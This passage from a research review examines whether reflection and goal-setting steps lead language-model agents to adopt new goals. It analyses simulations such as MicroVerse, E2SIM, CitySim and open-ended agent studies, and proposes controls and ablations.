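3. They classify the goal as one of the six kinds, from restatement to new goal. Two people do this independently, so that the researchers can check how often they agree.

The program writes reflections in every condition, so the logs should look alike, and the coders should find it hard to guess which condition each log came from.

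The results should distinguish between several accounts of what reflections do.

| What reflections mainly do | Normal compared with hidden | Agents without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the persona | The same goals, perhaps pursued more consistently | No difference |
| Strengthen goals the agent already has | The same goals, with more time spent on them | More time spent on goals from the first day |
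| Help agents adopt goals from others | More goals that trace back to a conversation or event | More such goals, perhaps by a wider margin |
| Create goals | More goals with no source before the reflection | More such goals here too |

The comparison with hidden reflections is essential because some new goals will appear without reflection. Suppose the normal runs average six new goals each, four of which appear first in a reflection. Without the comparison, we would credit reflection with all four. If the runs with hidden reflections average five new goals, reflection has added only about one, and the model would probably have introduced the other three through its plans.

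An invented goal can spread from agent to agent, as when Isabella invites friends to the mayoral announcement. Each run should therefore count as one result, however many agents it includes, and one run per condition is far too few. *MicroVerse* (2026) varied how readily its agents reflect but ran each setting only once, so chance could account for any differences.

In *PAVE*, the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, changes details such as the timing of scripted characters and the order in which agents act. A study of goals should also vary the model's choice of words, since an unexpected goal could come from the wording. In *Affordable Generative Agents*, new activities kept appearing over many runs, so a goal that appears only with reflection might also have appeared without it after a few more runs. Researchers should keep adding runs until new kinds of goals become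 rare in every condition.

The runs should also continue well past Valentine's Day and Klaus's deadline, because Isabella and Klaus already have projects until then. Two weeks would probably be long enough. In *Affordable Generative Agents*, three agents used about 1.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, over two game days. If usage grew in proportion to time, 20 two-week runs in each of the five conditions would use about a billion tokens with three agents.

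## When reflection may rewrite an agent's values and goals

In Smallville, a reflection is one of hundreds of memories that the program may select for the next prompt. Reflection affects an agent's decisions much more directly in *MicroVerse*, where the model may rewrite the agent's profile whenever it reflects, and the program then includes the new profile in the prompt every turn. *MicroVerse* is therefore a good place to look for new goals, if reflection can give agents any.

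### Twenty-five agents and too little water

The agents live in a desert of 50 by 50 cells and can see two cells in any direction. They lose water every turn, and an agent that runs out dies permanently. A machine at the centre, the Siphon, produces about 37 units of water a turn. Each turn an agent takes one of eight actions, such as moving, drinking, trading, talking or attacking a neighbour for its water. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, makes the decisions for all 25 agents.

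Each agent has a profile with a short backstory, core values, moral boundaries, a personality and goals. Kael, a former water engineer, wants a stable supply for the whole settlement. Skarn, a raider, wants to take the Siphon for his pack. The researchers arranged the agents in five bands from deeply helpful to ruthless. Mire, in the ruthless band, starts with no moral boundaries, and its goal is to see "how long any of this lasts".

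The program keeps two copies of each profile. The original never changes. The current profile starts out identical, but the model can edit it when the agent reflects. Every turn, the model reads both copies, along with what the agent can see, an index of its memories and a one-line intention describing what the agent is currently trying to do.

As in Smallville, reflection starts when the importance scores of new memories add up to a threshold, which was 60 in the main experiment. A score of 10 here means betraying or upholding a value central to who the agent is, whereas Smallville's scale doesn't depend on what the agent cares about. Moral crises therefore count heavily towards the next reflection. The model also selects which events to record, and its instructions include an explanation that high scores lead to reflection.

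When an agent reflects, the model reads both profiles and a selection of important memories. The Smallville prompts requested only insights. Here the researchers tell the model to draw conclusions, then "decide whether who you are now should change", and to revise the profile only if the experiences have genuinely changed the agent. They add that "most reflections change nothing, and that is the expected outcome".

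### What the agents added

The main experiment had three levels of thirst, with agents losing 1, 2 or 3 units of water a turn. The researchers ran each level three times, for up to 300 turns. Over the nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. Self-deception was the most common theme, with 27 boundaries (24%). Sela, a teacher looking for her scattered pupils, added "I will not lie to myself about why I am afraid". Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy".

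Another version of the *MicroVerse* abstract describes this theme as emerging "unprompted". That is true in the sense that the word "self-deception" appears nowhere in the prompts, but the model was told to compare two descriptions of the same character and judge whether the character had changed. The researchers also found the theme by reading the additions afterwards, and nobody has repeated the count independently.

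The ruthless agents' additions are easy to misread. In one run at the lowest level of thirst, the seven of them gained a net nine boundaries, which sounds like a moral awakening. The researchers then checked what the new lines were about. They first merged close paraphrases, using a measure of shared vocabulary:

overlap = words in both versions ÷ distinct words in either version

For example, Dross, a ruthless drifter, starts with a boundary against killing anyone who is no threat to him. The sentence stating it has 11 distinct words. Changing "kill" to "kill or harm" adds two more, so the versions share 11 of 13 words, an overlap of 0.85. That is above the cutoff of 0.8, and the pair also passes a second test of how well the sentences line up, so it counts as one revised boundary. Promises not to betray and not to lie to "someone who trusted me" share only 7 of 10 words, so they count as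 two boundaries.

The remaining changes were then sorted using a list of keywords, with some corrections by hand. By this count, the ruthless agents had a net gain of one boundary that protected other people. Mire had added five boundaries, four of which were about Mire or had no moral content.

The researchers had predicted that scarcity would erode moral boundaries. In the set of runs they report in detail, no band had a net loss of boundaries at any level of thirst. Nine agents changed their boundaries at the lowest level and four at each of the two higher levels. But only three of the 25 agents survived the run with the least thirst, and none survived the other two. An agent that dies on turn 12 has little time to change its boundaries, so these figures can't show how hardship affects moral boundaries.

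A second experiment varied the reflection threshold, with one 40-turn run at each setting. Five agents revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150. Their first revisions came on average on turn 18.6 at 40, turn 27 at 80 and turn 35 at 150. This is expected, because a higher threshold gives agents fewer chances to reflect. The ruthless agents gained two protective boundaries at 40, two at 80 and none at 150.

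The alternative abstract calls the system "threshold-robust", but eight revised profiles out of 75 are too few to support that. The researchers don't report how many of the other 67 agents reflected and kept their profiles unchanged. Without that number, we can't tell whether the model usually kept the profile after reflecting or rarely had the opportunity to change it.

### Hale's five revisions

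The most detailed case is Hale, a water trader whose profile calls him "constitutionally allergic to charity". His goal is to control the price of water and rely on demand rather than his own effort. In six of the nine main runs, he died before he could reflect. In another, he revised his profile five times but never completed a trade.

Hale's revisions increasingly distinguished being busy from behaving differently. He added that he must acknowledge when he fails to keep his boundaries, and he blamed his past failures on constant reorganising, not on a deliberate decision. Later, the word "search-theater" appeared, meaning going through the motions of a search. By the end, his personality description said that he was "capable of self-deception" and was learning to tell reorganisation from actual change.

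Hale's original profile has only one boundary, a promise not to seize by force what he can sell. When he writes about failing "these boundaries", he is presumably judging himself partly by boundaries that earlier reflections added. Klaus Mueller's reflections similarly built on one another when his enjoyment of a book became evidence of his dedication. Hale's self-criticism could therefore have grown with each revision even if his conduct stayed the same. His fifth rewrite, which discusses the difference between reorganisation and change, also appears to be mostly reorganisation.

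*MicroVerse* prints Hale's original goals but not his final ones. He may have ended the run as a trader who still wanted to control the price of water and had become unusually frank about failing to do so.

### Boundaries are not goals

The table compares some of the edits with the agents' original profiles and gives the closest of the six kinds of content.

| Agent | In the original profile | Added or changed | Closest kind |
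|---|---|---|---|
| Seraveth | She trusts no one fully, "least of all myself" | She won't rationalise inaction as strategy | Specification |
| Dross | He won't kill anyone who is no threat to him | He won't kill or harm such a person | Specification, though the edit widens the rule |
| Hale | He won't seize by force what he can sell | He has failed his boundaries by reorganising | Generalisation, if his memories bear it out |
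| Sela | The young and the weak come first | She won't lie to herself about why she is afraid | Generalisation about her fear, plus a resolution |
| Drusa, a cult leader | She won't lie about the faith, only about what it costs | She won't use spiritual language to mask the will to power | Unclear |

Seraveth's edit adds a boundary that looks new but isn't. Her profile already says she distrusts herself, and the new line names one thing she should distrust. Hale's and Sela's edits probably generalise from their memories, but checking that would require the memories given to the model. Some boundaries may also have come from other agents. The researchers plan to test whether changes spread through social contact but haven't yet done so.

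Drusa's edit is the best candidate for something new. Her original goal is to build a following that will die to put her at the Siphon, and her original values treat devotion as a resource to spend. Under her new boundary, that method is wrong. The boundary could come from an event in the desert, or the model could have generated it from general ideas about what is wrong with cult leaders.

Even so, a boundary is not a goal in the planning sense, because it doesn't give an agent anything to bring about. It rules out some ways of acting, which is one of the functions Michael Bratman gives to intentions. Sela could be honest with herself and still need a reason to walk north. At most, a boundary can make an old goal so hard to pursue that the agent drops it. If Drusa kept to her new rule, she might have to give up on her following and would then need something else to do.

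The profiles include goals, and the model could edit them at every reflection, but the researchers scored only the boundaries. For the threshold runs, the program saved each agent's original and final profiles, so it would be quick to compare the goals of the eight agents that changed.

The one-line intention would be even better evidence. It persists until the model changes it, and it describes what the agent is currently trying to do, so it is closer to a goal than the list in the profile. The model can also change it on any turn without reflecting. If Hale's intention had changed from finding buyers to finding water for strangers right after a revision, the revision might have caused the change. If the intention had changed ten turns earlier, the revision would only have added an existing change to the profile.

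### Does a new self-description change conduct?

The researchers say explicitly that they measured changes in self-description. Nothing in the desert enforces an agent's boundaries, so an agent can promise not to steal, then attack its neighbour on the next turn. The program logs every action, but the researchers have not tested whether a revision predicts what an agent does, and they leave that to later work.

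Other experiments suggest that text of this kind can affect how agents behave. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short statements of values and let them improve a program over 15 sessions. Across six tasks, agents whose values favoured bold change outscored agents with no values in about 69% of comparisons, while agents whose values favoured caution did so in about 37%. Agents with different values also wrote different kinds of programs. All of them had the same goal, a higher score, so the values changed how they pursued it.

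Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested what happens when a self-description changes and then changes back. The agent first had a cautious description, and its answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to install a security patch with incomplete information, scored 2.0 for decisiveness. With a description that favoured quick, confident answers, the score was 7.0. Tallam then let the agent collect memories under the new description, restored the cautious one and kept the memories. The score fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the shift remained:

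(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Changing the description clearly had an effect, at least on written answers, but it is less clear why the effect lasted. The memories came from users who rewarded speed and confidence, so the memories alone might have made the agent more decisive under any description. Tallam did not test an agent that collected the same memories while keeping its cautious description. In both studies, the researchers supplied the new text, whereas in *MicroVerse* the model itself rewrote the agent's profile. A model might ignore its own resolutions more easily than text supplied by researchers, particularly when the original profile is still in the prompt.

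### Experience, invitation or training

A ruthless agent that promises to protect others may have learned from its experience in the desert. The reflection prompt may also have encouraged the model to tell a story about change, or the model's training may have made it reluctant to keep playing a villain. *MicroVerse* raises all three possibilities and acknowledges that its experiments can't distinguish between them.

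Some edits fit what happened in the run, which suggests that experience caused them. Hale, for example, wrote about fruitless searching in a run in which he sold nothing. But the model was given his memories, so it would probably have described any change in those terms. It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from events. Every agent is told in its opening instructions that there is less water than people need. But at the lowest level of thirst, the Siphon's 37 units a turn are more than the 25 that the agents lose just by being alive, although acting and crossing the desert use extra water. A run with plenty of water, and instructions that say so, would show whether profiles change at the same rate without hardship.

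The prompt could encourage or discourage change. It sets two versions of a character side by side, which suggests a before-and-after story for the model to complete, and the opening instructions end by telling the agent to "become whoever you become". But the reflection prompt also presents no change as the normal result. That may have kept revisions rare while still influencing their subject, because a model that has to judge whether a character has really changed could easily end up writing about honesty with oneself.

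Some prompts ask for goals directly. In *EvoCorps* (2026), which simulates social media users, the prompt lists five topics for the model to reflect on, including how the user's interests have evolved and "Goals or objectives you might want to pursue". A goal in one of those reflections is weak evidence that experience produced it, because the prompt asked for one. *MicroVerse* suggests a useful way to test its own prompt, by hiding the original profile while the agent reflects.

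Outside evidence best supports training as the source of these values. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) gave six models an empty system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. The models could rewrite it, test the new version in conversations and stop whenever they liked. They had no assigned character or desert survival scenario. Over 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models. In one run, GPT-4o made 101 rounds of changes, and the same core values remained at the end.

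Two of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, belong to the same generation as the Haiku model in *MicroVerse*. Opus typically stopped after one to three rounds and wrote that further changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". This makes it less surprising that characters played by a related model worry about deceiving themselves. The number of revisions may also depend partly on the model, since Stroganov found that the choice of model affected whether and when revision stopped more than the instructions did.

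Liang and colleagues report a compatible result. When they let their coding agents revise their own values, the differences in performance narrowed, as the best-performing values did worse and the worst-performing did better. Rewriting may pull agents towards whatever the model would do by default, though agents with different values could also get similar scores.

Stroganov's models can't serve as a control group for the agents in the desert, because they were writing about themselves as assistants and he measured what their prompts contained rather than how they behaved. Training probably explains why honesty is such a common theme in *MicroVerse*, while experience may explain why Hale's version of honesty is about searching.

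The most useful next step would be to put agents with no assigned profile in the same desert, a control the researchers list as necessary but have not run. If those agents also resolved not to deceive themselves, the assigned characters would explain little of the theme. The desert and the prompt would still be possible causes, so researchers would also need the runs with ample water and with the original profile hidden.

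The researchers also proposed a more specific sign of training's influence. If training pulls characters towards kindness, ruthless agents should soften more often than helpful agents harden. In the threshold experiment, the ruthless agents gained four protective boundaries across three runs, while the deeply helpful agents had no net change. This fits the prediction, but four boundaries are very little evidence.

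### Changing dispositions and protecting them

In *MicroVerse*, reflection edits a text, and the model can interpret that text as it likes. Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, has reflection edit numbers instead. Each agent has four dispositions (calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic) and a table of probabilities for moving between them. Reflection raises or lowers a preference, V, for the disposition the agent has just acted on. The chance of entering a disposition is proportional to

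starting probability × e^(4V)

Every V starts at zero. Ignoring random noise, a reflection on behaviour that perfectly fits the agent's needs adds about 0.019 to V, so 26 such reflections multiply the odds of entering that disposition by about seven. In 30 runs of 600 steps, groups of five identical agents developed clearly different tables of probabilities, but the tables stayed identical when Liu switched the edit off.

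The comparison shows less than it seems to, because nothing else in the program can change the tables when the edit is off. The test also used no language model. "Reflection" here is a formula that compares an agent's behaviour with its needs, which drift at random and differently for each agent. The drift creates the differences between agents, and reflection makes them last. The test clearly shows how a feedback loop can turn small differences into settled character, but Liu supplied all four dispositions, and reflection could not add a fifth. A language model spoke for the finished agents in later interviews, after their profiles had already diverged.

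In *ID-RAG*, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) treat change in an agent's identity as a fault to prevent. They worry that an agent's core traits will weaken as it accumulates memories, so they keep its beliefs, values, traits and goals in a separate store. Before each action, the program looks up the relevant entries, such as Alice's conservative politics, and adds them to the prompt.

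They tested this with Alice and Bob, rival candidates for mayor in a simulated town, over seven game hours. With GPT-4o mini, Alice's final score on a 20-question quiz about her identity was 0.58, compared with 0.51 for a version that worked out its identity from memories, as the Smallville agents do. Bob's was 0.60, compared with 0.52. The agents with the store could consult it during the quiz, which gave them an advantage.

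The design allows reflections to update the store, but Platnick and colleagues kept it fixed in their experiments. Both candidates also had the same goal, winning the election, under every condition. The results therefore can't show whether reflection would have given them other goals. A second language model rated how well each action fitted the original identity, on a scale from 1 to 10, so Alice could lose marks for developing a worthwhile new cause just as easily as for forgetting what she stood for.

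*A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) addresses the opposite concern, that a character's history keeps pulling it back to what it already was. Its system limits how much of that history enters each step and has the model generate plausible outside events that the character didn't plan. Suppose the model generates a visit from a sailor, and John Lin then decides to learn to sail. His goal would count as adopted because the visit is in the record, even though the model made it up.

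## Agents with a separate step for setting goals

*MicroVerse* let the model edit an agent's goals at each reflection. Other systems manage the agent's memories in one part of the program and use a separate prompt to generate goals. These systems offer an indirect test of reflection, because turning off the goal prompt would do little harm if an agent's memories were enough to keep giving it goals.

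### Two weeks without new goals

*E2SIM* comes closest to running that test. It simulates ten people in one city, with six time slots a day. Each person has a fixed background, personality, habits and aspiration, such as becoming a professor. Each also starts with two or three "Stage Goals", which are outcomes that take many slots to reach, such as submitting a paper. In every slot, the program goes through these steps:

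1. It gives the model the person's aspiration, current state and latest observations. The state includes existing goals, plans, interests, messages, relationships and recent actions.
2. The model selects an existing Stage Goal, proposes a new one, or does neither. Goals it doesn't select stay active and keep their progress.
3. Separate prompts propose a work task and a life task small enough for the slot, and the model chooses one or both.
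4. The model writes several versions of what happens next, from good to bad, and the program picks one at random. A judging prompt then decides how much of it can happen and what it changes.

A goal made this way will usually have an obvious source. If a student who hopes to become a professor proposes a new study, the study is a sub-goal of becoming a professor. A goal prompted by a colleague's message is adopted. The model could also propose a goal with no source, but the researchers didn't trace the goals, so nobody knows how often that happens.

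For the ablation, the researchers switched off the creation of new Stage Goals and continued the simulation from day 60. On days 68–74, the ten people had no active project in 30% of their 420 time slots, compared with 1% in the full system. The difference took a week to appear, probably because people were still working on their old goals. New sequences of related actions averaged 2.0 actions instead of 8.7. Mei, who works on a children's hospital ward, went from coordinating cover for breaks to taking one break after another.

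Part of the 30% may come from how the test defines a project. If a project means an active Stage Goal, nothing can replace a goal once someone completes it. The shorter sequences are better evidence, since the switch didn't stop anyone from following an interest through eight connected actions. Each version ran only once, though, so some of the difference could be chance.

The people without new goals also scored higher for consistency with their own history, 58.5 out of 100 against 53.6. As with the believability ratings, an agent can score well without taking up anything new.

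### What the ablation left switched on

The researchers changed only the creation of new Stage Goals and left the rest of the code the same. The agents still had their plans, interests, known facts and goal histories, and outside events still reached them. A detailed record and a list of interests were not enough to keep them supplied with projects.

This result is limited because *E2SIM* has no reflection step like Smallville's that could stay on while goal creation was off. Its program shortens old history only by keeping the latest progress update for each goal and dropping the ones it replaces. The model never infers from Mei's memories that she is devoted to her colleagues. If it had, she might have found something to do for them instead of taking another break. Testing this would require a version with reflection on and goal creation off, which the researchers didn't run.

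They did test a running summary in another experiment. In four simpler systems, each run for 60 days, the model wrote people's actions directly, without a separate goal step. One replaced the full history with a summary that the model maintained, plus records of the last three days.

| System | Actions that nearly duplicated earlier ones | Meaningful sequences of events |
|---|---|---|
| *E2SIM* | 22.3% | 77 |
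| Full history | 73.5% | 14 |
| Full history, with instructions to avoid known errors | 62.8% | 37 |
| Each person's actions written separately from their own history | 60.5% | 30 |
| Running summary and three days of records | 71.0% | 23 |

Agents repeated themselves whether they had the summary or the full history, so condensing the record was not the main problem. The better result can't be attributed to the goal step alone, because the full system also includes random outcomes and outside events.

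Asking the model for goals doesn't fully solve the problem either. In early trials, the researchers had the model generate goals and then act on them. This reduced repetition somewhat, but the quality and variety of the goals still limited the behaviour, and the model didn't reliably use past events to form them. Working from a summary would probably make it harder to use those events. On a four-choice quiz about the simulation, the model that ran it, gpt-5.6-luna, answered 90% of the hard questions correctly with the full history. With compressed notes and three days of records, it answered 33% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

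### Goals drawn from circumstances

*CitySim* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) has both a reflection step and a goal-setting step, so it shows more clearly what designers use each one for. It simulated 1,000 residents of Tokyo using GPT-4o mini. Its reflection step closely follows Smallville's, but it runs at the end of each day, and its questions are specifically about the agent's habits, preferences and beliefs. One example insight is that the agent prefers to study in the evening.

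Beliefs about places have their own module. After each visit, the model rates the place for price, atmosphere, satisfaction and convenience, and the program combines each rating with the old belief:

new belief = K × new rating + (1 − K) × old belief

K = uncertainty of the old belief ÷ (uncertainty of the old belief + uncertainty of the rating)

An agent with no opinion of a cafe starts with a belief of 0.5. The starting uncertainties are 0.25 for the belief and 0.2 for the rating, so K is 0.56, and a first visit rated 0.9 raises the belief to 0.72. The belief is then less uncertain, so a second visit with the same rating raises it only to 0.79. Beliefs also fade slightly towards 0.5 each day.

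The long-term goal module runs once a month, or after a major event such as a change of job. The model receives the agent's persona, finances, social contacts, recent activities and current goals, along with four indicators that the program calculates:

- how much of the day the agent's basic needs were met
- whether income is below 90% of expenses
- whether the agent has had contact with fewer than three people in the past week
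- what share of the places visited in the past month the agent believes are satisfying

The model then writes goals for the next few weeks and for the longer term, which feed into the agent's plans. The listed inputs for this step do not include the nightly insights. *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (2026), which rebuilt the module independently, lists much the same inputs and also omits the insights. An insight could still influence the goals indirectly, for example by changing what the agent does that month.

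Suppose John Lin lived in this version of Tokyo and spoke to only two people in a week. The nightly reflection might conclude that he prefers quiet evenings, because its prompt is about preferences. From the same records, the goal module would flag him as isolated, and the model might propose that he join a club. That goal would come partly from John's record and partly from the designers' decision that two contacts are too few.

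Bougie and Watanabe removed each module in turn and had GPT-4o rate how human the agents seemed, from 1 to 5.

| Version | Activities | Dialogue | Mobility | Reactions to events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.37 | 4.23 | 4.14 | 4.09 |
| No belief module | 3.85 | 3.92 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| No long-term goals | 3.80 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.70 |

When agents lost their long-term goals, their scores fell by 0.57 for activities, 0.39 for reactions, 0.28 for dialogue and 0.26 for mobility. These figures contradict the paper's claim that dialogue and mobility were hurt most. The larger fall in activities makes sense, since agents use their free time partly to pursue long-term goals.

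They did not remove reflection. If it stayed on throughout, the nightly insights did not make up for the missing goals, at least by GPT-4o's ratings. But those ratings measure how human an agent seems, so they can't show whether it had fewer goals or only less convincing ones. Removing the needs module lowered the activity score even further, to 3.55, so the effect isn't specific to goals.

### Questions about progress

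An earlier design included goals in the reflective questions. *Metacognition is all you need?* (Toy, Tabor and MacAdam, 2024) added a step to Smallville-style agents in which the model periodically reviews an agent's memories and actions, scores the agent's progress towards its goals, and gives a reason for the score. If progress is poor, the model generates questions about how the agent could do better. The answers go into memory, as reflections do.

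Toy and colleagues distinguish this step from reflection. The step's questions are about strategy, so they mostly depend on an existing goal. A low score for John Lin's progress towards easier access to medication might lead to a suggestion of longer opening hours, but not ordinarily to a suggestion that he give up the pharmacy to sail.

The exception is a scenario in which agents face a zombie apocalypse and start with no goal. After some time, one agent's questions included "How can I survive this zombie apocalypse?" and where to go for safety. Survival was not in the agent's description, but zombies were killing people in the town, and wanting to survive is about the most predictable response a language model could write. The question also assumes the goal and is only about how to achieve it. The agents did not survive in 73% of these scenarios, and those that survived mostly hid where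 there were no zombies.

Toy and colleagues ran each scenario three times with different modules switched on and report that the new step outperformed the others. They mostly used Mistral 7B, a small model even then, with another language model as the judge. Their scoring rewarded agents for turning observations into higher-level thoughts, which favors any module that produces them. They didn't test whether agents in the zombie scenario would have tried to survive without the new step, though they very likely would have.

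### Models left to choose

Removing the task gives a better view of what the model contributes. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models without a task, three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the model could write to a lasting memory or message a human operator, who mostly just answered. It ended each cycle by writing itself a note that followed a template for reflection and planning.

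All 18 runs produced sustained activity, which Szeider sorted into three patterns.

| Model | Runs that built projects | Runs that experimented on the model itself | Runs that philosophised about the model's nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5 built a system for managing personal knowledge in one run, and Grok engineered emotions as memory functions in another. Opus moved from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship, to theories of consciousness. All the models had the same prompt, so these differences suggest that much of the choice came from the model. The evidence is limited because each model had only three runs, and the low randomness settings would make a model's runs resemble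 each other. However, Grok produced one run of each kind even with its randomness setting at zero.

The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and stated that "All activity must originate from you", so doing nothing would have disobeyed it. One o3 run began with the objective to "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration". The words "continuous exploration" repeat the prompt, and the knowledge base fits the prompt's description of a database of memories. In the terms used for John Lin, this objective is a specification of a goal that the prompt supplied.

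In one run, a Gemini agent asked about its purpose and was told that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. It then chose emergence as its first topic. The operator hadn't suggested studying emergence, but the topic probably came from the operator's wording, so it would be wrong to credit the model with inventing it.

A much larger experiment found far less initiative. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten mostly small or older models access to folders of public-service records, such as hospital staffing tables and budget proposals. Of 1,800 runs with these records and a short, open-ended prompt such as "Do what you want," 18.7% produced a file or a task that the model had set itself. In a sandbox without the records, the figure was 16.0%. When the prompt asked for a summary of the files, 86.0% of runs produced something.

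The models differed here too, from 0% of runs for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B. More than half of Apertus's open-ended runs produced only boilerplate, so a high rate was not always a sign of ambition. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the model wrote that it needed an instruction.

Claude Sonnet 4, which took part in both studies, pursued an inquiry in all three of its runs for Szeider. In the larger study, it produced a file or self-chosen task in only 32.2% of runs with the public-service records and 10.7% in the sandbox. The difference in instructions is a likely reason, though not the only one. The larger study might not have counted a philosophical inquiry as a product, and its agents could not message anyone. Still, a model may do little when a project is optional, even if it readily finds one when required to.

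### An agent told to propose its own tasks

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) explicitly required their agent to propose a task whenever the user doesn't supply one. The agent, built on the small model Qwen3-4B, reads its stored notes, writes the task, solves it using files and code, and saves a summary for the next run.

Over several unsupervised runs, the agent in Nachkov and colleagues' study decided to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter and several programs that check for square numbers. These could count as new goals in the strict sense, since no user had asked for them. But they are also standard programming exercises for beginners, and the researchers attribute the agent's choices to the model's training data. The model would probably propose a prime-number checker just as often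 with no history.

The prompt also affected the choice. The agent explored the files around it only when the prompt encouraged it to, and even then it often got stuck reading the same ones. A user could steer it towards more novel tasks, but the effect was short-lived because the agent didn't save the advice. These are qualitative observations of one small model, and a current model would very likely propose more interesting tasks. The dependence on stored notes is more likely to carry over to current models, because a model can't avoid repeating something it has no record of doing.

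### What the notes contributed

In the first cycle or run, there are no notes from earlier ones, so the first goal has to come from the instructions, the surroundings or the model. Notes could create goals only later. The o3 run that set out to build a knowledge base is a good case to follow, because Szeider describes it cycle by cycle:

1. In the first two cycles, the agent chose ant colonies as a topic and studied how ants find routes by following scent trails.
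2. In cycles 3 to 5, while analysing how ant-inspired algorithms fail, it had the idea of a "negative" scent that marks routes to avoid, and wrote an algorithm based on it.
3. In cycles 6 and 7, it worked out the mathematics and concluded that the negative scent could act as a safety shield.
4. In cycles 8 and 9, it planned an experiment and wrote the code, which it had no means of running.
5. In cycle 10, it went through the code by hand, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

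Most of this work continues a single project. The negative scent is interesting because nothing in the prompt pointed to it and the agent reached it by examining its own earlier work. It is best described as a sub-goal of the ant research, though it redirected everything that followed. Reflection on a record can apparently produce a sub-goal of this kind, but the notes may not have been essential even here, since the program also gave the model its full message history in every cycle.

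Nachkov and colleagues found that notes mainly prevented repetition. If the agent forgot to record a task it had done, or saved the result but not the task, it often proposed the same task in the next run. Recording the task, the action and the outcome together led to the most varied proposals. The notes kept the agent from proposing the calculator again, and the model then came up with the password generator.

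*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7, each left for 30 hours on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring. Every hour the program reset the island and the model's session and kept only the agent's files, which makes this the clearest separation of an agent's notes from its other memory. The agents had no task and no goal-setting step, although a persona file described them as curious and easily bored. They built towers, climbed hills, bowled with the rock and drew patterns on the ground.

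One agent made a ground pattern in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Each time, it read the list of what it had already built and chose a shape that wasn't on it, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. The list helped the agent choose each new goal and probably kept it making patterns from hour to hour. But the idea for the sailboat wasn't on the list. It came from the model, whose output described the boat as a companion to the earlier anchor.

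Cloos and colleagues also erased every mention of one technique, breaking the rock to make more blocks, from another agent's notes. When they asked the agent to build as many five-block towers as possible, its average fell from six to two, while its scores on three other tasks stayed the same. This is good evidence that notes store skills, but it doesn't show that they store goals, because the researchers had set the tasks.

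One of their observations is closer to the *E2SIM* result. When they used the coding assistant's automatic summaries to extend a single long session, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Starting a new session every hour, with the notes still available, helped. They give no figures for this, and the cause may have been the length and clutter of the session rather than the summaries. Still, this is another case in which a summarised history was not enough to keep an agent finding things to do.

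The same editing method would work on goals. Researchers could erase every mention of ground patterns from the files of the agent that drew them, then start a new session. If the agent goes back to drawing, the habit comes from the model or the island. If it starts climbing hills instead, the agent had kept the goal because of its notes. Researchers could also give its list to an agent that had never drawn anything, to test whether notes can start the habit.
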